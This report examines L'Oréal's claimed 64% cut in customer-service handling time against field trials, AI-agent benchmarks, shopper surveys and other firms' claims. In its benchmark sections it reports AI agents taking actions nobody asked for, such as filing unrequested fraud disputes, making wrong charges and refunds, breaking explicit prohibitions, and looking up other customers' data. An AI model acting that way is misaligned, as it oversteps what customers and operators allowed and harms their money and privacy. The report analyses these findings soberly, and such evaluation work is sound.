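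L'Oréal's web page *AI Services* promises "deeper, more personalised engagement with more consumers". Advisers who spend 64% less time on each case can serve more consumers. There is less evidence of deeper engagement, because the average would not have fallen so far if advisers had put the saved time back into their conversations. Routine cases may now take one minute while difficult ones get more time than before. Separate averages for each kind of request would show whether this is happening.

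Errors are harder to measure because time records don't show a wrong date in a reply or a code for the wrong brand. L'Oréal would need experienced advisers to check a random sample of closed cases from before and after the change, ideally without knowing which involved the assistant.

The tools save money only if the time they save is worth more than they cost. If an adviser costs $30 an hour (an invented figure), the 4.5 minutes saved on the average case are worth $2.25. The tools need to cost less than that per case, including the software, the setup and the staff who maintain them. Even then, L'Oréal benefits only if it pays for fewer hours or has other useful work for its advisers.

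## Field experiments with AI assistance for service workers

Several companies have given an AI tool to some of their advisers but not others. Comparing the two groups separates the tool's effect from everything else that changed, which isn't possible with L'Oréal's figures. In the best-known of these field experiments, advisers with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour. L'Oréal's 64% cut in handling time would mean about 180% more cases per hour.

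### Suggested replies at a software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025) studied 5,172 advisers who gave technical support by chat for a large software company. An AI assistant followed each chat and suggested what to write, and the advisers decided what to send.

Advisers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, partly because their chats were shorter and partly because they handled more of them at once. Gilbert + Tobin's *First study of whether generative AI makes human workers more efficient*, a law firm's summary of an earlier version of the paper, reported that chat length fell 9% and chats per adviser rose 14%. Shortening chats by 9% makes room for only about 10% more, so advisers must also have had slightly more chats open at a time.

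Advisers worked faster with no loss of quality on average, as customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved changed little. Customers were politer to advisers who had the assistant and asked to speak to a manager less often. Keegan, in the news article *Finally, hard data on a real-world AI business use case*, listed fewer angry customers among the study's main results.

The company introduced the assistant in phases between November 2020 and February 2021, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A staggered rollout like this gives researchers a comparison group for as long as some advisers are still waiting. In an invented example, advisers who get the assistant in December go from 2.0 issues per hour to 2.4, while those still waiting go from 2.0 to 2.1. Something other than the assistant, perhaps a quieter month, added 0.1 for everybody. The assistant's effect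 is therefore 0.3, while a simple before-and-after comparison would give 0.4.

The method works only if advisers still waiting for the tool would otherwise have developed in the same way as those who already had it. If managers gave it first to the teams they expected to improve, the method would overstate the tool's effect. Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, checked for this at another company, where advisers got an assistant on many different dates, by testing whether anything about the advisers before the rollout predicted how early they got it. With the assistant, advisers responded faster and customers' messages became more positive, but the assistant worked poorly when the company had already let the customer down once.

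The software company's result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the rollout ended almost two years before ChatGPT came out and the assistant used an early GPT model. The result is still useful as a carefully measured case of what happens when advisers get suggested text.

### Suggested replies at Alibaba

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a larger trial in early 2024 on Taobao, its main shopping site. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Generative AI in Action*. For four weeks, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen advisers and withheld it from 3,045 others. All had been in the job for less than a year. They handled returns, refunds, exchanges and similar problems, which makes their work closer to L'Oréal's customer service than technical support is.

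The assistant wrote two short messages for each chat, one naming the customer's problem and one proposing a solution. An adviser could send each message with one click, edit it first, or ignore it.

Access to the assistant shortened the time advisers needed to identify the problem by 7.9%, but the whole chat by only 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, already high at 38%, did not change significantly.

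These averages include many advisers who hardly used the assistant. About 18% never did, and advisers used a suggestion in just over a fifth of all chats. The effect of using the assistant is harder to measure than the effect of having it, because advisers choose when to use it and may do so mostly in simple chats. Ni and colleagues therefore rely on the random assignment. Put simply, they divide the difference between the two groups by the share of chats in which having the assistant led advisers to use it. That share was roughly a quarter, so the effects of use are about four times as large as the averages. Using the assistant cut the time taken to identify the problem by 27.6% and the length of the whole chat by 4.1%, and it raised ratings by 0.18 points. The calculation assumes that the assistant has no effect on people who ignore it. Advisers who never used it showed no significant change,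 which supports the assumption.

The effect on the whole chat is small partly because the assistant helped mainly with identifying the problem, which took about 36 seconds of an average chat of nearly eight minutes. Even doing this instantly would have saved less than 8% of the total. After that, an adviser might have to contact a seller or get approval for a refund through another system, and the assistant couldn't do either. It also didn't change what Alibaba allowed its advisers to offer, which may be why just as many customers came back.

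In an average chat, advisers spent about 261 seconds waiting for the customer to reply, and customers spent about 171 seconds waiting for the adviser. If every adviser had answered instantly, the average chat would have been about 37% shorter, or more if customers also had to write fewer messages. A 64% cut in the total length of a live chat would therefore be very hard to reach by speeding up the adviser alone.

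Ni and colleagues also published plain averages for the advisers who had the assistant, before and during the trial. Their average chat shortened from 534 seconds to 508, a fall of 5%. In the randomized comparison, the assistant reduced chat time by only 1.1%, so a company without a control group would have credited it with too much. The two calculations weight advisers differently and are only roughly comparable, but most of the fall probably had other causes. The advisers were new and still learning, and the trial ran over Chinese New Year. A before-and-after comparison can also understate the effect. The time needed to identify the problem fell by 6.2% in the plain averages, compared with a 7.9% reduction due to the assistant in the randomized comparison.

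### An AI agent with a human supervisor

Later in 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that replies to Taobao's customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which involved 647 advisers and about 680,000 chats. For 17 days in August, 302 of the advisers supervised the agent as it handled standard requests, and took over when it had trouble. They handled all other chats themselves, while advisers in the control group handled all their chats without the agent.

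Chats became 3.2% shorter overall, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. The chats that suited the AI agent, 5.8% of the total, became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings dropped by 0.41 points. The rest became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, even though the AI agent wasn't involved. If both kinds were about equally long, the chats that advisers handled alone accounted for more of the total time saved. With fewer customers to answer, advisers switched between conversations less often.

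The AI agent finished 35% of its chats without help, and these were 64.6% shorter than similar chats in the control group. The similarity to L'Oréal's 64% is a coincidence, because L'Oréal's figure covers cases that advisers close, while chats that software finishes alone correspond to the work of the company's website agent. The 64.6% estimate is probably too high, because the AI agent tends to finish the chats that turn out to be easy. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one on twelve characteristics, but matching can't fully account for this.

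Customers rated those chats 0.86 points lower, although they didn't come back any more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the AI agent's way of communicating lowered the ratings, since the agent seems to have solved the problems about as well as advisers did.

When an adviser had to take over, the outcome depended on the reason:

| Reason for the takeover | Share of the AI agent's chats | Chat length | Rating |
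|---|---|---|---|
| Request beyond the AI agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | no significant change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 points |
| Adviser decided to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 points |

Frustrated customers were also more likely to contact Taobao again. Advisers sent them fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers, perhaps because they thought the chat could not be saved. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, who worked on both Taobao trials, said in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that a human takeover "may not be effective at all" once a customer is strongly upset. For L'Oréal, this matters most on the YSL Beauty and Kiehl's sites, where advisers take over from the website agent and would have a better chance of helping customers if the handover were quick.

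### Beginners and experts

Suggested replies help weaker advisers most. In the earlier version of the paper, the least skilled fifth of advisers at the software company resolved 35% more issues per hour with the assistant, while the most skilled gained little. Advisers with the assistant did as well after two months at the company as advisers without it did after more than six.

A likely reason is that the assistant learned from the chats of the company's best advisers and passed their methods on. It gives beginners answers that would otherwise have taken them months to learn, but that experts already know. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which most advisers had seldom met but which came up often enough for the assistant to have learned from them. By contrast, every adviser learns to answer order status requests in the first week.

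CMSWire's *Can Generative AI Boost Productivity, Attitude of Customer Service Agents* reports that resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly among the software company's most skilled advisers, possibly because the AI suggestions distracted them.

The difference was wider on Taobao. Ni and colleagues divided the advisers into fifths by their pre-trial ratings. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest. Chats became 5.7% shorter in the lowest fifth and did not change significantly in the highest.

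However, sorting advisers by past scores can distort these estimates. Some advisers are in the lowest fifth because they had a bad month, and their ratings would have recovered without the assistant. Comparing them with control advisers in the same fifth should remove this effect. But the estimated gain of 0.81 is almost the same as the rise in the treated advisers' ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98, which would mean that similar advisers without the assistant hardly recovered at all. That is surprising, and the true gain may well be smaller. The loss among the best advisers could be exaggerated for the same reason.

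Some separate evidence suggests that the best advisers had trouble. When they used the assistant, they spent about 27% more time away in other chats, though this estimate is only weakly significant. They also took 9% longer to reply, and more of their customers wrote again within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues think these advisers opened another chat because they had saved time at the start of the first, so the original customer had to wait. The researchers found little sign that the best advisers had harder cases or relied on bad suggestions. These advisers used the assistant in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for advisers in the lowest fifth.

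Not every kind of AI tool helps beginners. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a review for the International Labour Organization, describes a telemarketing experiment in which AI found interested customers and salespeople then tried to persuade them. The better salespeople gained, but the weaker ones were left with more of the difficult conversations. L'Oréal's website agent could have a similar effect by taking away the easy requests that new advisers learn from.

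### The results on one scale

Some of these studies measure output per hour and others measure the length of a chat. Converting output per hour into time per issue makes the results easier to compare. If advisers resolve 1.15 issues in the time they used to need for one, each issue takes 1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87 of the old time, a cut of 13%.

| Group | Time per issue or chat | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
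| Software company, all advisers with access | −13% | +15% |
| Software company, least skilled fifth | −26% | +35% |
| Taobao, access to suggestions (Ni and colleagues) | −1.1% | +1.1% |
| Taobao, use of suggestions (Ni and colleagues) | −4.1% | +4.3% |
| Taobao, supervised AI agent, all chats (Wang and colleagues) | −3.2% | +3.3% |
| L'Oréal, before and after | −64% | +180% |

The output figures for Taobao assume that advisers keep the same number of chats open at once. Even allowing for that, L'Oréal's change is much larger. A company would need more than seven successive improvements of 15% to multiply its output by 2.8. If L'Oréal's assistant had raised output as much as the software company's did, the average case would have gone from seven minutes to about 6.1.

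Studies of other kinds of work give results closer to the software company's. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined the available research across many tasks and found an average productivity gain of 17%. Time savings over a whole working week tend to be smaller, because people use AI for only part of their work. Merola and colleagues cite surveys in which American users reported saving 5.4% of their hours and Korean workers 3.8%.

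### Why L'Oréal's cut is so much larger

The most promising explanation is that L'Oréal's assistant carries out tasks as well as suggesting text. At the software company and in Taobao's trial of suggestions, advisers still had to do everything else themselves. An assistant that creates a discount code in one minute instead of ten shortens work that those tools didn't do. The Taobao results fit this explanation, since the suggestions saved a good deal of time in the stage they were made for and little elsewhere. But they don't test it, because Taobao's AI agent carried out tasks in place of the adviser, whereas L'Oréal's assistant works on the adviser's instructions.

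Newer models probably help too, because their drafts fit the prompt more often and need less editing. All three trials used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't measure how much today's models would add. Comparing the trials suggests that a newer model doesn't guarantee a larger gain. Taobao's suggestions came from a model about three years newer than the software company's but saved much less time. However, the work was different, because technical support involves long conversations about complicated problems, where a good suggestion can save more time than in a short chat about a refund.

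A slow starting process would also leave more time to save. Taobao's advisers already had a searchable library of replies and fixed procedures for common problems, and Alibaba paid them by the chat, which rewarded speed. At L'Oréal, an adviser needed about 15 screens to issue a discount code. The trials can partly test this explanation by comparing slower and faster advisers under the same conditions. Less skilled advisers saved more time, but even the least skilled fifth at the software company saved only about 26% per issue. Their slowness came from inexperience, though, and an assistant may remove more of the delay when the cause is bad software.

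The difference in study design matters, and the Taobao trial measured its effect directly. Changes other than the AI assistance shortened chats there by about four percentage points over two months. L'Oréal may have compared periods much further apart, with new software in between, so other changes could have contributed more, but they would have had to be very large to account for most of a 64% cut. Weaker designs also don't always give higher results. Coupé and Wu found some evidence that experiments show larger gains than studies without random assignment.

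Selection adds to the difference between the 64% figure and the trial results. Researchers usually publish whatever average they find in a trial, whereas Salesforce can choose which customers to advertise. If a hundred companies buy the same software, Salesforce is likely to advertise the one that started with the slowest screens and had the best year. That company's figure can be correct and still be a poor guide to what other companies can expect.

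L'Oréal could run a trial to separate the value of drafting replies from the value of carrying out tasks. Some advisers would get an assistant that only drafts replies, others would get one that can also issue codes and arrange refunds, and a third group would work as before. Phone support needs separate tests because every experiment here that has results involved written chats. AEA RCT Registry's *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* describes a trial at a large technology company that gave sales and support staff several AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls. The researchers plan to measure customer satisfaction, how many employees leave, and whether those with the tools keep learning.

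## Tests of AI agents that work without a human, and surveys of shoppers

L'Oréal's website agent replies to shoppers without an adviser reading its answers first, so experiments in which advisers stay in charge can't show how well it works. Even Taobao's AI agent had advisers supervising it. Most tests of AI agents working alone are simulations, in which one language model plays the customer and another acts as the customer service agent.

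### A simulated shop

Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, built the best-known of these tests, *τ-bench* (2024). Its 115 retail tasks are set in an imaginary online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.

The AI agent gets a document of shop rules and a set of permitted actions, such as looking up an order, cancelling it or arranging a return. The simulated customer gets private instructions. In one task she is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, but the shop's rules let her do only one of the two. Her instructions are to ask how much each option saves, choose the one that saves more, and be very brief, because she is in debt and sad. The AI agent has to calculate that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both amounts, and arrange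 the return.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the correct final version. To pass, the AI agent must have recorded the bottle's return, changed nothing else, and given both amounts in its replies. There is no partial credit, and politeness doesn't affect the score. Grading is quick and objective because each task has exactly one right outcome, but it misses some mistakes. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm would pass, although the rules require confirmation.

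Salesforce, which supplies L'Oréal's tools, has its own tests. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 19 kinds of service and sales tasks in a working Salesforce system filled with invented business records. In half of the test, simulated customers reveal what they know a little at a time, so the agent has to ask for the rest. CRMArena-Pro mostly grades the agent's answers, whereas τ-bench grades the changes the agent makes to the records.

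*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), published on 2 December, is a stricter Salesforce test. Its 555 tasks can require certain actions in a set order, a correct final record and a correct reply, and an AI agent passes a task only if it meets all of that task's requirements. In one run, the agent replied correctly but put a $15.50 purchase through twice, so the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Sixteen models made about 6,400 attempts at tasks with a graded reply, and in 650 of them the reply was right but something else was wrong.

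### How scores have changed

GPT-4o, the best model in the first τ-bench results, completed 61% of the retail tasks, while GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 20%. Yao and colleagues read through 36 of GPT-4o's failures. In more than half, the model had used a wrong detail or given the customer wrong information, for example by picking the wrong lamp from the catalogue. In a quarter, it had taken the wrong kind of action, often because it overlooked a shop rule. In the rest, it had dealt with only part of a request.

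Princeton's *TAU-bench Retail* ranking shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 72% by early 2025. *GRADUS* (2026) reports scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% for GPT-5.2 on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. The highest retail score in CRM-Agent-Bench is similar, at 91.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Sierra has also added harder tasks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates support for mobile phones, where the customer has to do some of the work, such as switching off airplane mode. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The newest scores for both come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in its *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* and *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

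| Simulated work | Best score when the test came out | Newest best score |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 61% (2024) | 89% (2026) |
| Phone support | 49% (2025) | 99% (2026) |
| Bank | 25% (March 2026) | 51% (2026) |

The shop's two scores aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different versions of the test and the task writers made mistakes. Sierra corrected many of the tasks in 2026, after audits by Amazon and others.

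The first CRMArena-Pro scores were much lower. The best model succeeded 58% of the time when a consumer's request included everything the AI agent needed, but only about 30% when the agent had to ask for missing details. On tasks that followed a set procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 90% to 40%. Huang and colleagues looked at 20 of its failures and found that in nine it had not collected all the information. Those models are now well out of date, but shoppers asking where their order is still leave out the order number.

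Retail is also one of the easier subjects. In CRM-Agent-Bench, the tasks labelled customer support were the hardest of nine business areas. The average score on them was 56%, and the highest was 68%.

### Succeeding every time

An AI agent that succeeds 95% of the time completes eight independent tasks in a row only 66% of the time, since 0.95 multiplied by itself eight times is 0.66. Yao and colleagues built this idea into their test with a measure called pass^k, the chance that an AI agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. If it succeeds in c out of n trial runs, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the successful ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all of them:

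pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

If an agent succeeds in three of four runs, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%.

The measure separates AI agents that have the same average success rate. Suppose one agent always succeeds at 90% of tasks and always fails at the other 10%, while a second has a 90% chance of succeeding at any task. If a task counts only when the agent succeeds in all eight attempts, the first still scores 90% but the second drops to 43%. A company would much rather have the first, because it can find out which requests go wrong and send those to advisers, while the second could fail on any request.

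Real models fall between the two. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, and succeeded in all eight attempts on under 25% of them. That is poor, but the second figure would have been 2% if every task had the same chance of failure.

| Model and test | Average success | All three attempts | If failures were purely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, τ²-bench | 90% | 82% | 73% |
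| Gemini 3.8 Flash, CRM-Agent-Bench | 86% | 78% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Sol, BizAgentBench | 61% | 40% | 23% |

The last row comes from *BizAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on longer business tasks. Long tasks are still hard for the other strong models too. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 64%. It also had the highest average, 66.5%, in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which repeated each task 20 times in areas including retail and banking.

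*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models, released over about two years, gave the same result each time, handled rephrased requests and predicted their own errors. Reliability improved much less than average success, though it improved more in customer service than in open-ended research tasks. The customer service results come from only 26 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

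They also argue that how reliable an AI agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. By their reasoning, software that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant but unacceptable without supervision. L'Oréal has both kinds of tool. An adviser can discard a bad draft from the adviser assistant, but a shopper who gets a wrong delivery date from the website agent has no reason to doubt it.

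### Tracking a parcel and disputing a refund

For an order status request, the website agent has to verify the shopper, look up one record and report what it contains. This changes nothing in L'Oréal's systems, so the software can retry a failed lookup.

A disputed refund takes more steps. Suppose a shopper writes that her perfume never arrived, but the courier's record shows it was delivered. The AI agent has to decide whether to believe her, find the rule that applies, check whether she has had refunds before, and calculate the amount after any discount. It then has to issue the refund only once, without also sending a replacement. Each extra step is another chance to fail. If every step works 98% of the time, a three-step task succeeds 94% of the time and a ten-step task 82%.

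The banking tasks are a good guide to this kind of work. In Sierra's example of a disputed transaction, the AI agent may have to find the right policy across several documents, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that the average banking task requires 9.5 actions and information from 18.6 documents. Even when researchers gave the best model of March 2026 exactly the documents it needed, it solved only about 40% of the tasks. Some models did everything required but also did things nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card.

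AI agents also make mistakes with money in simpler settings. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

Most of the τ-bench retail tasks involve returns, exchanges or changes to an order, and GPT-4o failed more often on tasks that required more changes. Looking up a parcel requires no changes, so a current model should do better on order status requests than its retail score of about 90%, at least when the tracking record is correct.

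### What the simulations leave out

Simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in 18 of the τ-bench retail tasks with real people from four countries, keeping GPT-4o as the AI agent. The simulated customers were more polite than the real people and asked more questions.

GPT-4o succeeded in 45% of the conversations with Americans. It averaged 50% on the same tasks with simulated customers, so the overall drop was small. Its 61% is not a fair comparison, because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks from six levels of difficulty for this study. Results differed more between groups of people. White speakers of Standard American English got what they needed 51% of the time, compared with 39% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged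 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%, although the second group had only 22 participants. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may understand dialects better. L'Oréal could check by comparing how often its website agent loses shoppers who write in different ways, or hands them over to a human.

The score also depends on which model plays the customer. With GPT-4o as the AI agent, the success rate ranged from 67% to 76% across simulated customers. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of the retail conversations and serious errors in 12%. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) repeats the comparison with real people and adds a survey after each conversation, since a database check can't measure whether the customer was happy.

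These tests have limited coverage of fraud. The τ-bench shop, for example, has little to test how an agent handles an impostor who already knows the order number and email address, and a shop that verifies people by those details would let the impostor in. Huang and colleagues tested whether AI agents protect other people's data, and in 2025 the models almost never refused to look up another customer's details. Explicit instructions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals only to 24%, which is a good reason to restrict lookups with ordinary software instead. Newer models do better, but in CRM-Agent-Bench, about 9% of attempts at tasks with an explicit prohibition still broke it.

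For order status requests, the most important thing these tests leave out is bad tracking data. The database in a simulation is complete and correct, so an AI agent that reads it properly is always right. Couriers' records can be incomplete or wrong. If a parcel's last scan was four days ago, nobody knows where it is, and the shopper may need someone to phone the courier. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made some of the AI agents' actions fail, and most models coped well. But an outdated record looks just like a good one, without the error message that a failed lookup produces.

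AI agents also do worse on the phone than in written chat. Sierra found that they completed 26% to 38% of tasks in realistic simulated calls, compared with about 85% for the best text models. They often failed at the start because they misheard a letter in a name or email address, and the customer never got past the identity check.

### What a 60% automation rate requires

The test scores suggest that today's models are good enough to meet L'Oréal's goal of automating 60% of order status requests. Success probably depends more on how many shoppers use the website agent, how many pass the identity check and how good the tracking data are.

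Suppose, for example, that 100 shoppers have an order status request, and 85 ask the website agent while 15 email or phone. Of the 85, 90% pass the identity check, and 90% of those have a usable tracking record, so the agent could help 69. If it answers 95% of them correctly, it resolves 65 requests. At 89%, the best τ²-bench retail score above, it would still resolve 61. But if only 75 shoppers had used the agent, it would resolve only about 60 requests even if it made no mistakes.

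If the 60% covers all 25 North American brands, L'Oréal will have to put the website agent on more sites, because YSL Beauty and Kiehl's are unlikely to receive most of the requests.

Cost should not be much of an obstacle. In CRM-Agent-Bench, where the average task is more complicated than finding a parcel, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about three cents per task and Claude Opus 5 cost 34 cents.

A goal of 60% also leaves 40% of requests for advisers, which is sensible. An AI agent that answers all 100 shoppers and gets 40 wrong is far worse than one that answers 60 correctly and passes the other 40 to advisers, even though both give 60 correct answers. So L'Oréal needs to know the error rate among the automated requests as well as the automation rate.

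It also needs to know how many shoppers gave up. In the example, 85 shoppers used the website agent and it resolved 65 requests. If eight of the other 20 shoppers reached an adviser and 12 closed the window, the true automation rate would be 65%, but a company that counts every request without an adviser as automated would report 77%. If all 20 had given up, it would report 85%, so an AI agent that annoys more shoppers into leaving would score higher.

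Satisfied shoppers and those who gave up are hard to tell apart in a chat log, because both close the window. In a simulation, the grading program has the customer's instructions and the correct result. L'Oréal has neither, but it can check whether the website agent found a tracking record and gave the shopper the information in it, and whether the same person wrote or phoned within the next few days. Some of those who gave up will contact an adviser later and others will find the parcel on the courier's own site, but the website agent resolved neither group's request.

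### What shoppers accept and how they rate it

PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of the news site PYMNTS, found that shoppers accept help from AI but only 24% would let an AI agent shop and pay for them. PYMNTS, which doesn't sell customer service software, reported this alongside L'Oréal's 60% goal.

The two percentages have little to do with each other. An AI agent that shops and pays can spend a customer's money on the wrong thing, while one that looks up a parcel the customer has already bought can at worst give a wrong answer or reveal an address. Someone who would never let software choose a $90 perfume may be happy to let it check when the perfume will arrive. "Shop and pay" also combines two permissions, so the 76% would include any shopper who would let an AI agent fill a basket but wants to press the payment button herself.

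Reliability is a more relevant worry. Rabanser and colleagues cite a global study of more than 80,000 people by Anthropic, which sells AI models. The study covered AI in general, not shopping, and the most common concern was unreliability, including false answers and the effort of checking them. For order status requests, L'Oréal can make checking easy by linking to the courier's tracking page in every reply.

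A survey of what people will accept doesn't measure how they will feel afterwards. Taobao's customers rated chats lower when the AI agent finished them alone, although it seems to have solved their problems about as well as advisers did. Those chats included requests more complicated than parcel tracking, where a shopper mainly wants a date and may not care who provides it.

L'Oréal could find out by asking shoppers for a rating right after the website agent replies, and asking the same question of shoppers whose order status request went to an adviser. It would also have to contact some of the shoppers who left before getting an answer, because they are the least likely to fill in a survey and probably the least satisfied.

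## Other companies' reports and employment data

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced a result that sounds similar to L'Oréal's. It said its new AI assistant settled customers' requests in under two minutes, down from 11, and did the work of 700 full-time people.

The two results measure different things. Klarna's assistant answers customers directly, so it is comparable to L'Oréal's website agent, not its adviser assistant. The 11 minutes can hardly have been handling time, either. Klarna counted 2.3 million conversations in the assistant's first month. At 11 minutes of adviser work each, these would have required about 420,000 hours, or at least 2,600 full-time people. Seven hundred people could have spent at most three minutes on each. Klarna probably measured how long customers took to get an answer, including time when an adviser was busy in other chats.

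In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the software was doing the work of 853 people. Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, an article on a Polish telecoms site, concludes that Klarna still needed specialists for complicated cases. The headline means "Klarna laid off 700 workers", but the figure Klarna had announced was an estimate of how many people the same work would have required, and Klarna outsourced most of its customer service anyway.

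Salesforce reported a much larger change in its own staff. Marc Benioff, its chief executive, said on a podcast in 2025 that the company had gone from about 9,000 support workers to about 5,000, and that AI agents were handling roughly half of customer conversations. Those are presumably the easier half, which should take less than half of the working time, so AI alone may not explain the 44% cut in staff. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of support workers into other jobs such as sales, but that accounts for only a small part of the 4,000. The company also sells the software, so Benioff had a reason to credit AI with as much of the reduction as he could.

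In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service workers because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had misjudged whether it needed the jobs, and let the workers stay.

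The 2,000 weekly calls that the bank said its bot had avoided could not justify cutting 45 jobs, though the bank may have had other reasons to expect less work. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week work 1,710 hours, so 2,000 fewer calls would free that much time only if each call took 51 minutes. At seven minutes per call, the bot saved about 233 hours a week, which is the work of six people, or perhaps nine after allowing for breaks and quiet periods.

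Dr Martens, a British bootmaker that sells about ten million pairs a year, has also reported gains from using Salesforce's AI agents. According to Kelly (2026), in *We have an ambition to be the world's most desired premium footwear*, the company's customer satisfaction was falling and the agents are helping to reverse the decline. This is weak evidence that the software caused the improvement. Companies often buy a new tool when things are going badly, and satisfaction that fell because of a temporary problem, such as a winter of late deliveries, would recover anyway.

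Cloud Science Labs, a consultancy that installs Salesforce's software, describes an AI agent that handles 40,000 conversations a month for a global jewellery retailer. The consultancy doesn't name the retailer, but the description fits Pandora.

At L'Oréal's old average of seven minutes, 40,000 conversations would take advisers about 4,700 hours, or a month's work for 29 full-time people. The AI agent probably replaced much less work, because it also recommends products and gives styling advice. Many shoppers who ask software which earrings go with a necklace would never have written to an adviser.

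### Why published successes are a poor sample

Suppliers choose which customers to write about, and those customers have to agree. *B2B Case Studies Featuring L'Oréal as the Customer*, a web page that collects suppliers' case studies, lists more than a dozen about L'Oréal. One supplier made the selection of interns seven times faster, and another reduced the carbon footprint of the website for L'Oréal's annual report. L'Oréal buys so much software that some of it must have been disappointing, but suppliers have no reason to publish those cases.

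Choosing only the best results can greatly overstate the average. Suppose that 100 companies install the same adviser assistant and that it cuts their handling times by 15% on average, with about two thirds of the companies falling between a 5% increase and a 35% cut. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of the 100 will typically report a cut of about 65%, and the best five will average about 56%. Around 23 companies will have become slower. A reader who sees only the five best results will expect a cut nearly four times the true average.

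These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one company could publish a 64% cut even if the tool's average effect were modest. They are not evidence that L'Oréal was merely lucky. Finding out whether it was would require results from every company that bought the tool, or from a group of them chosen in advance.

*Deux ans d'Agentforce* (2026), from the French trade site LeMagIT, reports that two years after Salesforce launched its AI agent platform, the company still had trouble presenting large-scale deployments, and its French-speaking customers' projects were narrow. L'Oréal's assistant, which is used across 25 brands, may therefore be unusual for its size as well as its result.

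Published failures are a biased sample too. Journalists like stories about companies that replace people with software and then have to bring people back, which is why so many people have heard about Klarna. Commonwealth Bank's mistake became public because its workers' union contradicted the bank. Journalists don't cover a retailer that quietly switches off a mediocre chatbot, or one that saves 10% and keeps using it, so we can't work out a success rate by counting well-known successes and failures.

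### From minutes saved to jobs

A company can convert its handling time into the number of advisers it needs:

advisers needed = cases × handling time ÷ hours each adviser spends on cases

The table uses L'Oréal's two averages, but the other numbers are invented. They describe a hypothetical service department that handles 100,000 cases a month, where each adviser spends 100 hours a month on cases and the rest of the time on training, breaks and waiting for customers.

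| Situation | Cases a month | Minutes per case | Advisers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 100,000 | 7 | 117 |
| Same cases, all the time saved | 100,000 | 2.5 | 42 |
| 30% more cases | 130,000 | 2.5 | 54 |
| Advisers spend longer with each customer | 100,000 | 4 | 67 |
| More cases and longer conversations | 130,000 | 4 | 87 |

A 64% cut in handling time leads to a 64% cut in jobs only in the second row. In the last row, the company keeps about three quarters of its advisers, answers more customers and gives each customer an extra minute and a half, which advisers might use to check a draft or recommend a moisturiser.

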